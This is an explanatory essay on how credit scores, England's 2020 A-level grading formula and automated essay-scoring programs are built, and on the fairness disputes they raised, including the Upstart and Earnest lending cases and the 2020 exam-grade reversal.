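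The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other things. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the act, divides all ways of evaluating applicants into two categories. It describes a credit scoring system, in the wording of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), as one that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness "mechanically". Such a system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

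1. Its builders compared samples of creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who had applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
2. They designed it to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts and running costs.
3. They developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it from time to time and adjusts it so that it keeps its predictive power.

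Every other method is "judgmental", even if a computer carries it out. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that a lender may legally automate its decisions with a system that fails these conditions. If a loan officer turns her hunches into a spreadsheet that awards points, the law still treats the result as her judgment.

The label's only advantage to a lender is that a validated system may use age as a predictive factor, according to Federal Reserve testimony (2010). The system still may not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. A lender using a judgmental system may consider age only to work out something else that matters, such as whether an applicant will retire and lose income before the loan ends. No lender may score applicants on race, color, religion, national origin or sex.

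The four conditions test prediction. None of them requires a lender to check whether the system makes more mistakes about one group than another, and the second leaves it largely to the lender to decide what makes an applicant creditworthy. Meeting them shows a good deal about a score's accuracy but very little about its fairness. Lenders sometimes claim more. College Ave, a student lender, told a group of senators in 2020 that its automated system "prevents human bias related to manual processing". That may well be true, but automating the processing doesn't remove the lender's choice of what counts as creditworthy.

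### What the score predicts, and from which records

The best-known American scores, such as FICO's, estimate the chance that a person will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next two years. A borrower who is often 60 days late but always catches up therefore counts as a success, while one who misses three payments after an operation and later repays in full counts as a failure, the same as one who never pays again. These cutoffs are reasonable choices, but a lender making five-year loans might want to know about years three to five.

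The choice of outcome can determine whether a lender's past decisions look biased. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British company that made high-cost loans and assigned applicants to its examiners more or less at random. If the examiners held everyone to the same standard, the loans they only just approved should be about equally profitable for every group. But these borderline loans brought in more long-run profit when they went to immigrants and older people, which means the examiners had been stricter with those groups. On the short-run measure the company used to evaluate its examiners, the same decisions showed no bias.

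A score also depends on what reaches the credit bureaus, the companies that keep people's credit files. American files mostly record credit cards, mortgages, car loans and student loans. Few landlords report rent that arrives on time, but a debt collector may report a tenant's unpaid final bill, so one dispute over a deposit can do lasting damage to the score of a tenant whose ten years of punctual rent were never recorded. The rules also change. Since 2023 the three national bureaus have left out medical debts under $500. For about a year after payments on federal student loans resumed in 2023, the government did not report missed payments to the bureaus, so a borrower who stopped paying in early 2024 could keep a good score for months longer than one who stopped a year later.

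Some adults have no credit file, or one too thin to score. They are disproportionately young people, recent immigrants and people on low incomes. In 2015 the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 26 million adults had no file. In 2025 it cut that estimate by about half. A lender who rejects people in this group does not learn whether they would have repaid. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an audit by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, found that the lending company's model was trained only on loans that the company had approved and applicants had accepted. If an earlier version wrongly rejected reliable people, the data could not correct the mistake.

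### The cut-off

Suppose a lender earns 5 if a borrower repays a loan and loses 45 if the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of default, the expected profit is 5(1 − p) − 45p, which is zero when p = 5/50, or 10%. For a second lender that earns 15 on a repaid loan and loses the same 45 on a default, the break-even point is 15/60, or 25%. An applicant with an 18% risk of default would cost the first lender 4 on average and earn the second 4.2. The first would therefore reject her and the second would accept her, even if both buy the same accurate score from the same company.

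The second lender approves more applicants but charges more for its loans. Neither lender counts the harm a default does to the borrower, who may lose a car or pay more for credit for years. If the second lender valued that harm at 30 and counted it as its own loss, its break-even risk would fall to 15/90, or about 17%, and it would turn her down to protect her. People would disagree about whether that is responsible lending or paternalism.

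The cut-off also affects how unequal a lender's decisions look. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants each:

| Risk of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 700 | 500 |
| 10% to 25% | 200 | 350 |
| Above 25% | 100 | 150 |

A lender with a cut-off of 10% approves 500 people in group B for every 700 in group A, a ratio of 0.71. A second lender, which uses the same score with a cut-off of 25% and charges its customers more, approves 850 for every 900, a ratio of 0.94. Auditors often use this ratio, and many would investigate only the first lender.

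### Thin files and loan officers

A credit score can be accurate on average for a group but do little to distinguish the people in it. Suppose half of a group has a 5% risk of default and the other half a 20% risk. If their credit files contain enough information to tell the two halves apart, a lender with a 10% cut-off approves the safer half. If the files contain too little, everyone gets a score of 12.5% and the lender rejects them all. The score is still calibrated, since 12.5% of the group would default. With a 25% cut-off, the lender would approve them all, so imprecise scores do the most harm to people in groups whose average risk is above the cut-off.

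Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that credit scores in the American mortgage market predicted default 5 to 10% less accurately for minority and low-income applicants. The main cause was these applicants' sparse credit files rather than the design of the scoring formula, so writing a separate formula for each group would not solve the problem. They estimate that equally precise scores would roughly halve the gap in approval rates between disadvantaged applicants and others. That estimate comes from an economic model of the market, so it is less certain than the finding about accuracy.

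The usual alternative to a score is a loan officer, and there is good evidence that removing loan officers can help. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small businesses government-backed loans during the pandemic. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they began lending more to Black-owned firms. But the government carried the risk of default, so lenders didn't need to predict it, and the study doesn't show that credit scores are fair.

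The evidence on ordinary mortgages is more mixed. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers of equal risk. Online lenders had a smaller gap than other lenders on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but about the same gap on loans guaranteed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Pricing software can charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, with no loan officer involved.

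How much loan officers still discriminate is disputed. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a statement from the National Consumer Law Center, writes that lenders turn down mortgage applicants of color more often than white ones regardless of credit score and income. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used fuller applicant data, including recommendations from the race-blind software that most lenders consult. They found that differences in recorded risk explained most of the gap in denials, and that unrecorded differences in risk explained at least part of the remaining one or two percentage points. The software also approved minority applicants less often. If these findings are right, replacing the remaining loan officers would close only a small part of the gap, so most of the argument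 has to be about the records and the formula.

### Upstart and the value of a school

Upstart is a California company whose software approves and prices consumer loans for banks. Its model uses more than 1,500 variables, some of them about education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for people with student debt, tested it by applying for dozens of loans online. According to KPBS (2020), the group posed each time as the same 24-year-old financial analyst in New York, earning $50,000 a year, and changed only the school he had attended. The center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* states that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black school, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

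Regulators had already objected to lenders using data about borrowers' colleges. The Department of Education publishes a "cohort default rate" for each college, the rate at which its former students default on their federal loans. In 2012 the CFPB warned that lenders who used this rate might charge minority students more than equally creditworthy white ones, and in 2014 another regulator acted against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient for using it to set prices. Instead of default rates, Upstart used average admission test scores to sort colleges into eight bands, according to *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, from Senator Warren's office.

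The senators thought this raised the same problem. In both cases the lender judges an applicant partly by what other people at her college did, which she can't change, and minority students more often attend colleges with high default rates or low test scores. MeasureOne, a company that turns students' transcripts into a credit score, told the senators that it ignores the college and the subject for this reason and counts an A the same from any college. A lender might reply that this is unfair to students who earned their A at a harder college, and either way the company has to judge what a degree is worth.

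Upstart called the nonprofit's study inaccurate and misleading. Its model was not given the names of colleges or the race of their students. Test-score bands were less closely related to race than ordinary credit scores. Black applicants made up 18% of the lowest band of colleges and 11% of the highest, but 25% of the lowest FICO band and 8% of the highest. Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted as often as the model predicted or slightly more, whereas a model biased against them would have overstated their risk. Compared with a traditional model that Upstart had built to the CFPB's specifications, Upstart's lending model raised the approval rate for Black applicants in 2019 by 46% and lowered their interest rates by 25%.

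That last comparison shows less about equality than it seems to, because white applicants' approval rate also rose by 46%. If the traditional model approved 40 of every 100 white applicants and 28 of every 100 Black applicants, raising both rates by 46% would give about 58 and 41, and the ratio between them would stay at 0.70. Upstart tested whether its model made existing gaps worse, and the model passed in every quarter the company reported. The senators wanted to compare Black applicants with similar white applicants, and Upstart did not dispute that the Howard graduate would pay more. Upstart and the senators could both be right, since a model can help people of every race and still charge one graduate more because of his college.

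### The monitor and the alternative model

In July 2020 the nonprofit and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, told Upstart in a letter that its algorithm probably broke the law. That December the three agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the company's lending. Before the testing began, Upstart stopped using admission test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that their average as a group matched that of the other colleges. A Howard graduate's score would now depend on how Howard compared with other colleges in that group. Upstart chose the 80% threshold itself, and federal agencies define minority-serving institutions differently.

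The firm first looked for close proxies, meaning variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they reveal something like race or age. It found no good evidence of any, but it could not rule out that the model internally combined harmless variables into a proxy, which is a risk with any complex system of this kind.

It then tested for disparate impact, which means asking whether the model burdens a protected group disproportionately, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. The firm compared approval rates between groups and treated a ratio below 0.90 as serious. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and the differences in price were too small to count by the firm's standard. But the price tests came after Upstart had changed its treatment of colleges, so they can't show whether the 2020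 criticism was fair.

A gap in approvals is common and does not by itself break the law, but it obliged the firm to look for an alternative. The firm trained many versions of the model with different variables and settings. It found one that would have reduced the gap for Black applicants and probably been good enough for Upstart's business, but the two sides then disagreed about what "good enough" meant.

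Any model's error varies with the sample of loans used to measure it. Relman Colfax estimated that the average error of Upstart's model would fall within 10 points of its reported value about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax reasoned that since Upstart was willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, it should accept an alternative model whose average error fell within the same range. Upstart preferred to run both models on the same samples and check whether one was reliably more accurate.

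Upstart is right that one lending model can be consistently more accurate than another even when the accuracy of both varies over time by more than the gap between them. But the legal test is whether the less discriminatory alternative would serve the purpose reasonably well, and a small gap may not matter. In one experiment, Upstart trained an ordinary model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. The second was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least one point before replacing a model.

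Much of the disagreement may have come from the target variable. Upstart's model predicts both whether a borrower will default and whether she will repay early, because early repayment deprives investors of interest. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) notes in a footnote that an alternative model was almost indistinguishable from Upstart's at predicting default alone. If so, the accuracy at stake was mostly in predicting early repayment. Investors have good reason to care about that, but few people would call a borrower less creditworthy for repaying early.

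Upstart argued that it differs from a bank because it depends on money from lenders and investors, who will leave if its predictions get worse. The monitor accepted that a court might agree and require an alternative model to be just as accurate as the original. It warned that lenders would rarely adopt an alternative under such a rule, since they have already tuned the original to do as well as possible on the measure used for the comparison. The two sides had not settled this when the monitoring ended in March 2024, though Upstart had by then adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 line. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes the company calling the approval gap an "industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity.

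### Earnest's scorecard

Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest included the cohort default rate in the score it gave people who wanted to refinance their student loans, and a higher score meant a better interest rate. According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, people at Earnest had picked the variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. If they never tested that expectation against records of past borrowers, the scorecard would count as judgmental under Regulation B, even though a computer added up the points.

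The office alleged that the default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. It also said that until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter might offer a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. According to the office, Earnest later designed a model for new student loans partly or wholly to reproduce these decisions. If that is accurate, the new model would have applied the underwriters' preferences more consistently than the underwriters had.

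In 2020, Earnest had told the senators that its decisions were highly automated, that people mostly checked inputs, and that its compliance team tested for discrimination wherever an employee's judgment affected a decision. But the Massachusetts office alleged that it had done no such testing of its judgmental lending. Earnest also told the senators that its main refinancing product no longer used applicants' colleges, only their type of degree, which it weighted by historical unemployment rates. It approved 64.2% of applicants from colleges with many minority students and 73.5% of the rest, a ratio of 0.87, and attributed the difference to income and credit history.

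The company denied the allegations and any breach of the law, and said it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), it agreed to pay $2.5 million, report regularly on its compliance, test its models every year, stop using default rates and college rankings, and drop a rule that rejected anyone without at least a green card. The case shows what a state will pursue, but no court ruled on the allegations, so it doesn't establish what the law requires.

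### The argument over disparate impact

Federal regulators have since stopped pursuing claims of disparate impact in lending. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allowed, and in November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B. The final rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), it largely follows the proposal. The rule also makes it harder to claim that a lender discouraged people from applying, and restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups on better terms. Upstart had proposed one of these programs during the monitoring to serve such borrowers, but the other parties declined to endorse it. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped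 enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The agency concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). It also notes that the Supreme Court has never held that disparate-impact claims are available under every antidiscrimination law. In 2015 the Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, but it relied partly on a phrase in that act that ECOA lacks. Supporters of the old rule can point to ECOA's history, since Regulation B long stated that Congress had intended lenders to face the "effects test" that the Court applied to employers in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

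In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so the CFPB's interpretation of the act is not final. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns lenders that courts may not agree with the agency. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

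Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but intent is hard to find in a model that chooses among 1,500 variables by how well they predict repayment. Upstart could charge Howard graduates more without anyone there intending to. Without disparate impact, Regulation B does not require a lender whose model does this to check whether another model would work as well. Massachusetts argued that Earnest's use of default rates broke the federal act and therefore state law. A state bringing the same case today would do better to rely on its own statutes.

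Some states have such rules, and lenders are fighting them too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's complaint that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The complaint has some basis. To find a less discriminatory model, a lender has to know or estimate applicants' race, as Upstart does from surnames and addresses, and then choose a model based on its results for each race. But the lender then applies the same formula to every applicant, and the formula doesn't include race.

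The strength of the objection depends on how accurate the alternative model is. If two models predict repayment equally well, a lender that keeps the one that rejects more Black applicants can't defend its choice by pointing to accuracy. If the alternative predicts worse, investors will earn less or other borrowers will pay more, and the lender can fairly ask who decided that they should. The Upstart monitor studied the company for more than three years with unusual access to its data, but the two sides still could not agree on whether the alternative predicted repayment as well as Upstart's model.

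## England's 2020 exam grades

In the summer of 2020, exam boards in England had to award grades for exams that students never sat, so nobody will ever know which grades were right. The boards calculated most A-level grades with a statistical formula approved by Ofqual, the exams regulator, which now also decides how far they may use AI in marking. The formula was far simpler than a language model, and Ofqual published it with its reasons for choosing most of the settings, so the human choices behind it are easier to find than in most AI systems.

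### Why the teachers' grades were not enough

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. They included GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which universities use to choose students. He said pupils would get a grade based on what they would most likely have achieved. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years".

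Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report published with the A-level results on 13 August, explains how Ofqual tried to do both. Schools sent the exam boards a grade for each pupil in each subject and a ranking of the pupils. Awarding the teachers' grades would have been simplest, but research on earlier years suggested that about a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. Lockdown had also left no time to agree a common standard across thousands of schools. Almost all the teachers Ofqual later interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

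The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* from 25.2% to 37.7% in one year. In 2019 that share had changed by about one percentage point. Teachers are much better at ranking their pupils than at estimating their grades, so Ofqual kept the rankings and, in most classes, used a formula to set how many of each grade to award.

Ofqual wrote that any uncertainty in the grades was "unbiased" and that its approach had been "proven" not to favour or harm any social or demographic group more than others. On results day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the grades robust and dependable.

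### The formula

For each subject in each school, and for each grade, the formula predicted the share of pupils who would get that grade or better:

P = (1 − r)c + r(c + q − p)

- P is the predicted share for this year's pupils.
- c is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or better in the subject, over three years for A levels and up to two for GCSEs.
- q is the share of this year's pupils who would get it if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar earlier results.
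- p is the same national prediction for the school's past pupils.
- r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results the exam boards could trace. They used the lower of the figures for this year's pupils and past ones.

For A levels, "earlier results" meant GCSEs. The boards sorted pupils nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE grade and worked out how often pupils in each band got each A-level grade. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 3.8% of the sixth band. Adding up these chances for all the pupils in a school gives p or q.

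The formula simplifies to P = c + r(q − p), which is the school's past record adjusted for a change in its intake. Suppose that 10% of a school's past pupils got an A or better in history (c), though their GCSEs predicted 20% (p). This year's pupils' GCSEs predict 30% (q), and the boards can trace earlier results for 80% of them (r). Then P = 10 + 0.8 × (30 − 20) = 18%, or 4.5 pupils in a class of 25. The calculation uses nothing that these pupils did in two years of A-level history, so the result would be the same if ten of them had been working at A standard.

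Suppose a second school has an identical class, but 30% of its past pupils got an A or better although their GCSEs also pointed to 20%. Its P is 30 + 0.8 × (30 − 20) = 38%, or 9.5 pupils. The two classes have the same GCSE results, but the second gets about five more top grades because of how past pupils did. That may be a sensible forecast for a school, since some schools do teach history better than others, but it is much less informative about the sixth-best pupil in the first class.

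The boards dealt with the half pupil by turning each pupil's place in the ranking into an artificial mark. In the first class, the fifth pupil's mark falls exactly on the boundary between an A and a B. The boards then moved the boundaries for the whole country to bring each subject's grade totals close to a national prediction, so whether this pupil got an A would depend on the grades in other schools.

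### What Ofqual had to decide

Ofqual acknowledged that grading pupils too low would do far more harm than grading them too high, but it still decided to keep national results broadly in line with earlier years. It cited the minister's direction and fairness to pupils from 2019 and 2021 who would compete with the 2020 group for jobs and university places.

Limiting grade inflation does not always make grades less accurate. If the pupils of 2020 were about as good as those of 2019, roughly a third of the A and A* grades that teachers gave must have been too high. But when the national number of top grades is fixed, every pupil whom the formula wrongly lifts over a boundary takes that grade from another pupil. A regulator that cared most about not holding anyone back would have let the total rise much further and accepted more undeserved As. Ofqual put stability first, though it allowed some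 limited leniency.

By default, Ofqual's model relied on the school's past results. Mock exams and coursework could affect a pupil's grade only through the teachers' ranking, or through the teachers' grades in small classes. Ofqual also chose to ignore whether a school was improving, because trends rarely last. Only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. This is a good statistical reason, but it did not help pupils at a school that really had improved. Someone made this objection before the results came out, warning that "inequality will be baked into the system" if students were judged on their schools' record and not on individual merit. The message is among the emails that Schools Week (2021) published after a freedom-of-information request.

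Past results are a poor guide when there are few of them, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size with an average that combined the 2020 entry with past entries. Below 5 on this measure, pupils kept their teachers' grades. Above 15, the formula alone set the grade distribution, and in between Ofqual blended the two. If a school entered the same number of pupils for an A level every year, the measure was one and a half times the class size, so classes of up to three kept their teachers' grades and classes of ten or more got the formula.

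Ofqual knew that this would favour small classes, because teachers' grades were generous. It simulated three pairs of cut-offs, assuming that teachers would put 30% of pupils one grade too high. Cut-offs of 1 and 10 added 0.43 percentage points to the national share of A and A* grades, 5 and 15 added 0.89, and 10 and 20 added 1.51. Ofqual could have cancelled out the increase by lowering grades in larger classes, but it refused to disadvantage those pupils.

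The effect varied enormously by subject. In Latin, 72% of schools had small entries, and the share of A and A* grades came out 19.7 points above the national prediction. In maths, only 9% of schools had small entries and the excess was 0.4 points. It also varied by type of school, as Ofqual's figures for A and A* grades show:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
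| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual said such differences also occur in a typical year, but they had been much smaller the year before, when all five types fell by between 1.1 and 1.9 points. Class size is the most likely explanation, since independent schools tend to have small classes and colleges large ones. The rule about small classes helped independent schools most, though it does not mention fees and there is no sign that anyone at Ofqual wanted to help those schools.

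### The grades of 13 August

The exam boards lowered about 281,000 of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or 39.1%. They lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. They raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Ofqual highlighted a different figure from the same data, that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's.

| Share of A-level entries | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Grades issued on 13 August 2020 |
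|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| C or better | 75.5% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| E or better (a pass) | 97.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The results were better than in 2019 at every grade, but for many pupils they were much worse than their teachers had predicted. Teachers had expected 0.3% of entries to fail, but 1.8% did, a difference of nearly 11,000 entries. A pupil could be given a failing grade for an exam she had never taken because enough earlier pupils at her school had failed it.

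### How good was the defence?

Ofqual's best argument for its formula was that teachers grade inconsistently. If one school grades strictly and another generously, two equally good pupils will get different grades, and the pupil at the strict school may lose a university place to the other. A formula that ignores teachers' grades removes this unfairness, at least in classes large enough for it to apply. Schools' past results also give a rough check on whether a sudden improvement is believable.

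The accuracy figures are weaker support than they look. Ofqual tested eleven models by using earlier years to predict 2019 grades, and chose the one that did best overall, taking into account fairness between groups and ease of use. When Ofqual left out schools with fewer than ten entries, the chosen model put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But giving every pupil in 2019 a B would have put 68% of them within one grade, and one grade is often enough to lose a university place.

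Ofqual also had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked the pupils in each school by the marks they had scored. The test therefore shows how well the formula works when the ranking is perfect. In 2020 the formula had to rely on rankings by teachers, some of whom had hundreds of pupils to compare. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment 2020 exams in UK* (2020), issued a week before the results, repeated a warning by the statistician Guy Nason that rankings are especially uncertain in the middle. A teacher may know who her best two pupils are but have no idea whether the twelfth is better than the thirteenth. If a grade boundary fell between the twelfth and thirteenth, the formula gave them different grades.

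Ofqual had already argued that ordinary marking is unreliable too, and that the formula matched pupils' exact grades about as often as two competent examiners would agree on them. This is true, and it should make people less confident in exam grades in general. But in an ordinary year, a pupil who suspects a mistake can ask someone to look at her script again, which pupils couldn't do in 2020 because there were no scripts.

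For its equality analysis, Ofqual compared the 2020 grades with those of 2018 and 2019 by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and neighbourhood deprivation. The gaps hardly changed. Black students got an A or better in 16.4% of their entries in 2019 and 17.7% in 2020. For white students, the figures were 24.7% and 25.5%. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the formula lowered grades by similar amounts across socio-economic groups. It took more A and A* grades from better-off pupils and lowered poorer pupils' results more at the lower grades.

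This is reasonable evidence that the formula did not widen the gaps between these groups. Ofqual explained that the design made widening unlikely, because if each school gets roughly the same results as before and its intake stays the same, the gaps will also stay roughly the same. The analysis cannot show whether individuals got the right grades, because errors within a group can cancel out. If the formula wrongly lowered one poor pupil's grade and wrongly raised another's by the same amount, the average for poor pupils would not change.

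The rankings could be biased as well. Ofqual considered correcting for this by group but decided against it because it could not tell which schools were biased or by how much. Most people who answered its consultation agreed. If a teacher ranked a pupil too low because of her accent, nothing later in the process would have moved her up.

### The dispute over the confidentiality agreement

Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, first wrote to Ofqual on 9 April 2020 (*RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*). Ofqual did not announce that it had a technical advisory group, or name its members, until after its main consultation. The Society thought that too few of them were independent of government and the exam regulators, and proposed adding two of its own fellows. Ofqual would consider the fellows only if they signed a confidentiality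 agreement that gave the Society "real concern", according to a letter that Witherspoon and Deborah Ashby, the Society's president, sent to the Office for Statistics Regulation on 14 August (Ashby and Witherspoon 2020).

The Society said that the agreement would have stopped its fellows from commenting on the model that Ofqual eventually chose. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* puts the alleged gag at five years. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, published the text, Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020), to show that the Society was wrong. He said that it "does not preclude anyone from commenting on the model" and barred only the disclosure of confidential information shared within the group, as quoted in Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*. Taylor (2020) also said that Ofqual had sent the Society assurances on 3 July, and asked it to correct the suspicion it had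 caused. The Society stood by its criticism in a second letter from Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), and its chief executive called Ofqual's defence "desperate".

Even if Taylor was right about the wording, the Society could still have had reason to worry. Until Ofqual published the details of the model on results day, an adviser would have had trouble criticising them in public without revealing what the group had discussed.

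The public had even less say over the details. Ofqual consulted on its principles, and 54% of those who responded agreed that past results should count for more than teachers' grades. But Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020) reports, citing the regulator's minutes, that Ofqual consulted the exam boards on the final model and chose not to consult the public. The public could therefore debate whether to use past results, but could not work out how the formula would affect a particular class until pupils had their grades.

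### After the reversal

Pupils protested, some outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The same rule applied to GCSE pupils, whose results were due that week.

Because every student now had at least the grade their teacher had given, at least 37.7% of A-level entries in England ended up with an A or A*, about one and a half times the 2019 share. The true figure can't have been much higher, since the formula had given only 2.2% of entries a higher grade than the teacher had. In 2021, when teachers again decided the grades, the share passed 44%. Ofqual brought it back close to the 2019 level in 2023.

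The reversal raised the grades of pupils whom the formula had underrated, but it also restored the inconsistency between schools that Ofqual had tried to remove. In May, Ofqual had told schools which years of past results it would use, partly to help those that wanted to base their grades on data. If a school had used this information to keep its grades close to its past results, its pupils now had lower grades than equally good pupils at a school that had graded more generously. Most pupils at the cautious school gained nothing from the reversal.

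On 26 August Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. Two weeks earlier he had vouched for the grades it produced. The algorithm had worked as Ofqual designed it, keeping national results near those of earlier years, as Johnson's education secretary had asked.

The Office for Statistics Regulation had by then agreed to review the models. AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) quotes Witherspoon blaming a lack of transparency for distress to thousands of students. The regulator's review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used broadly similar methods. Whittaker's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* reports the regulator's concern that public bodies might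 now be "less willing" to use statistical models to support their decisions.

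## Essay marking by AI and what a rubric leaves open

In 2020, England graded pupils with a formula, without any exam scripts. Computers had been scoring pupils' own writing since the 1960s, at first by counting features of the text.

### Counting commas

In 1966 Ellis Page, a professor at the University of Connecticut and former English teacher, published the first results of Project Essay Grade. Page separated the qualities that a teacher values in an essay, such as fluency and good diction, from the things a computer could count. He called the countable stand-ins "proxes", and they included essay length, the number of commas and average word length. The program found the weights for the proxes that most closely reproduced teachers' scores on a set of essays, then applied those weights to new essays. Its scores agreed with a teacher's about as closely as two teachers' scores agreed with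 each other.

Stronger writers tend to build longer sentences and so use more commas. Teachers don't give marks for commas, but an AI marker can use them as a clue to the quality of an essay, as long as pupils don't know that they count. A pupil who does know can add commas without writing any better.

In 1999 the testing company ETS began using its own program, e-rater, alongside a human reader to score essays on the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. It invited writing experts to try to fool the program. One of them wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got the top score. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students on a generator that turned three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. A commercial scoring program gave the generator's essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6.

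ETS's own researchers found that e-rater also scored honest essays differently from human readers. It gave test-takers from mainland China higher scores and African American test-takers lower ones, although it applied the same formula to everyone.

Most of this research has used short pieces of about 300 words, scored for the quality of the writing and often written by people learning English. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, compares the older engines with language models. The designers of an older engine choose the features it counts, so an expert can trace any mark back to them. The engine may, however, copy the prejudices of the markers whose scores it learned from. A general language model that works from a prompt has not learned from those markers, but it may have absorbed other biases from its training text. No one outside the company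 that built it, including the exam board, can list what that text contained.

### State tests and a teacher in Lowell

A survey by Vice found that at least 21 American states used automated scoring in their standardised tests by 2019. Texas extended it to most written answers in December 2023. The state's engine was trained on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. It sends an answer to a human scorer when its confidence is low or when the answer contains something unfamiliar, such as slang or another language, and people rescore about a quarter of the answers. The state needed fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from 6,000 the year before, and expected to save at least $15 million a year.

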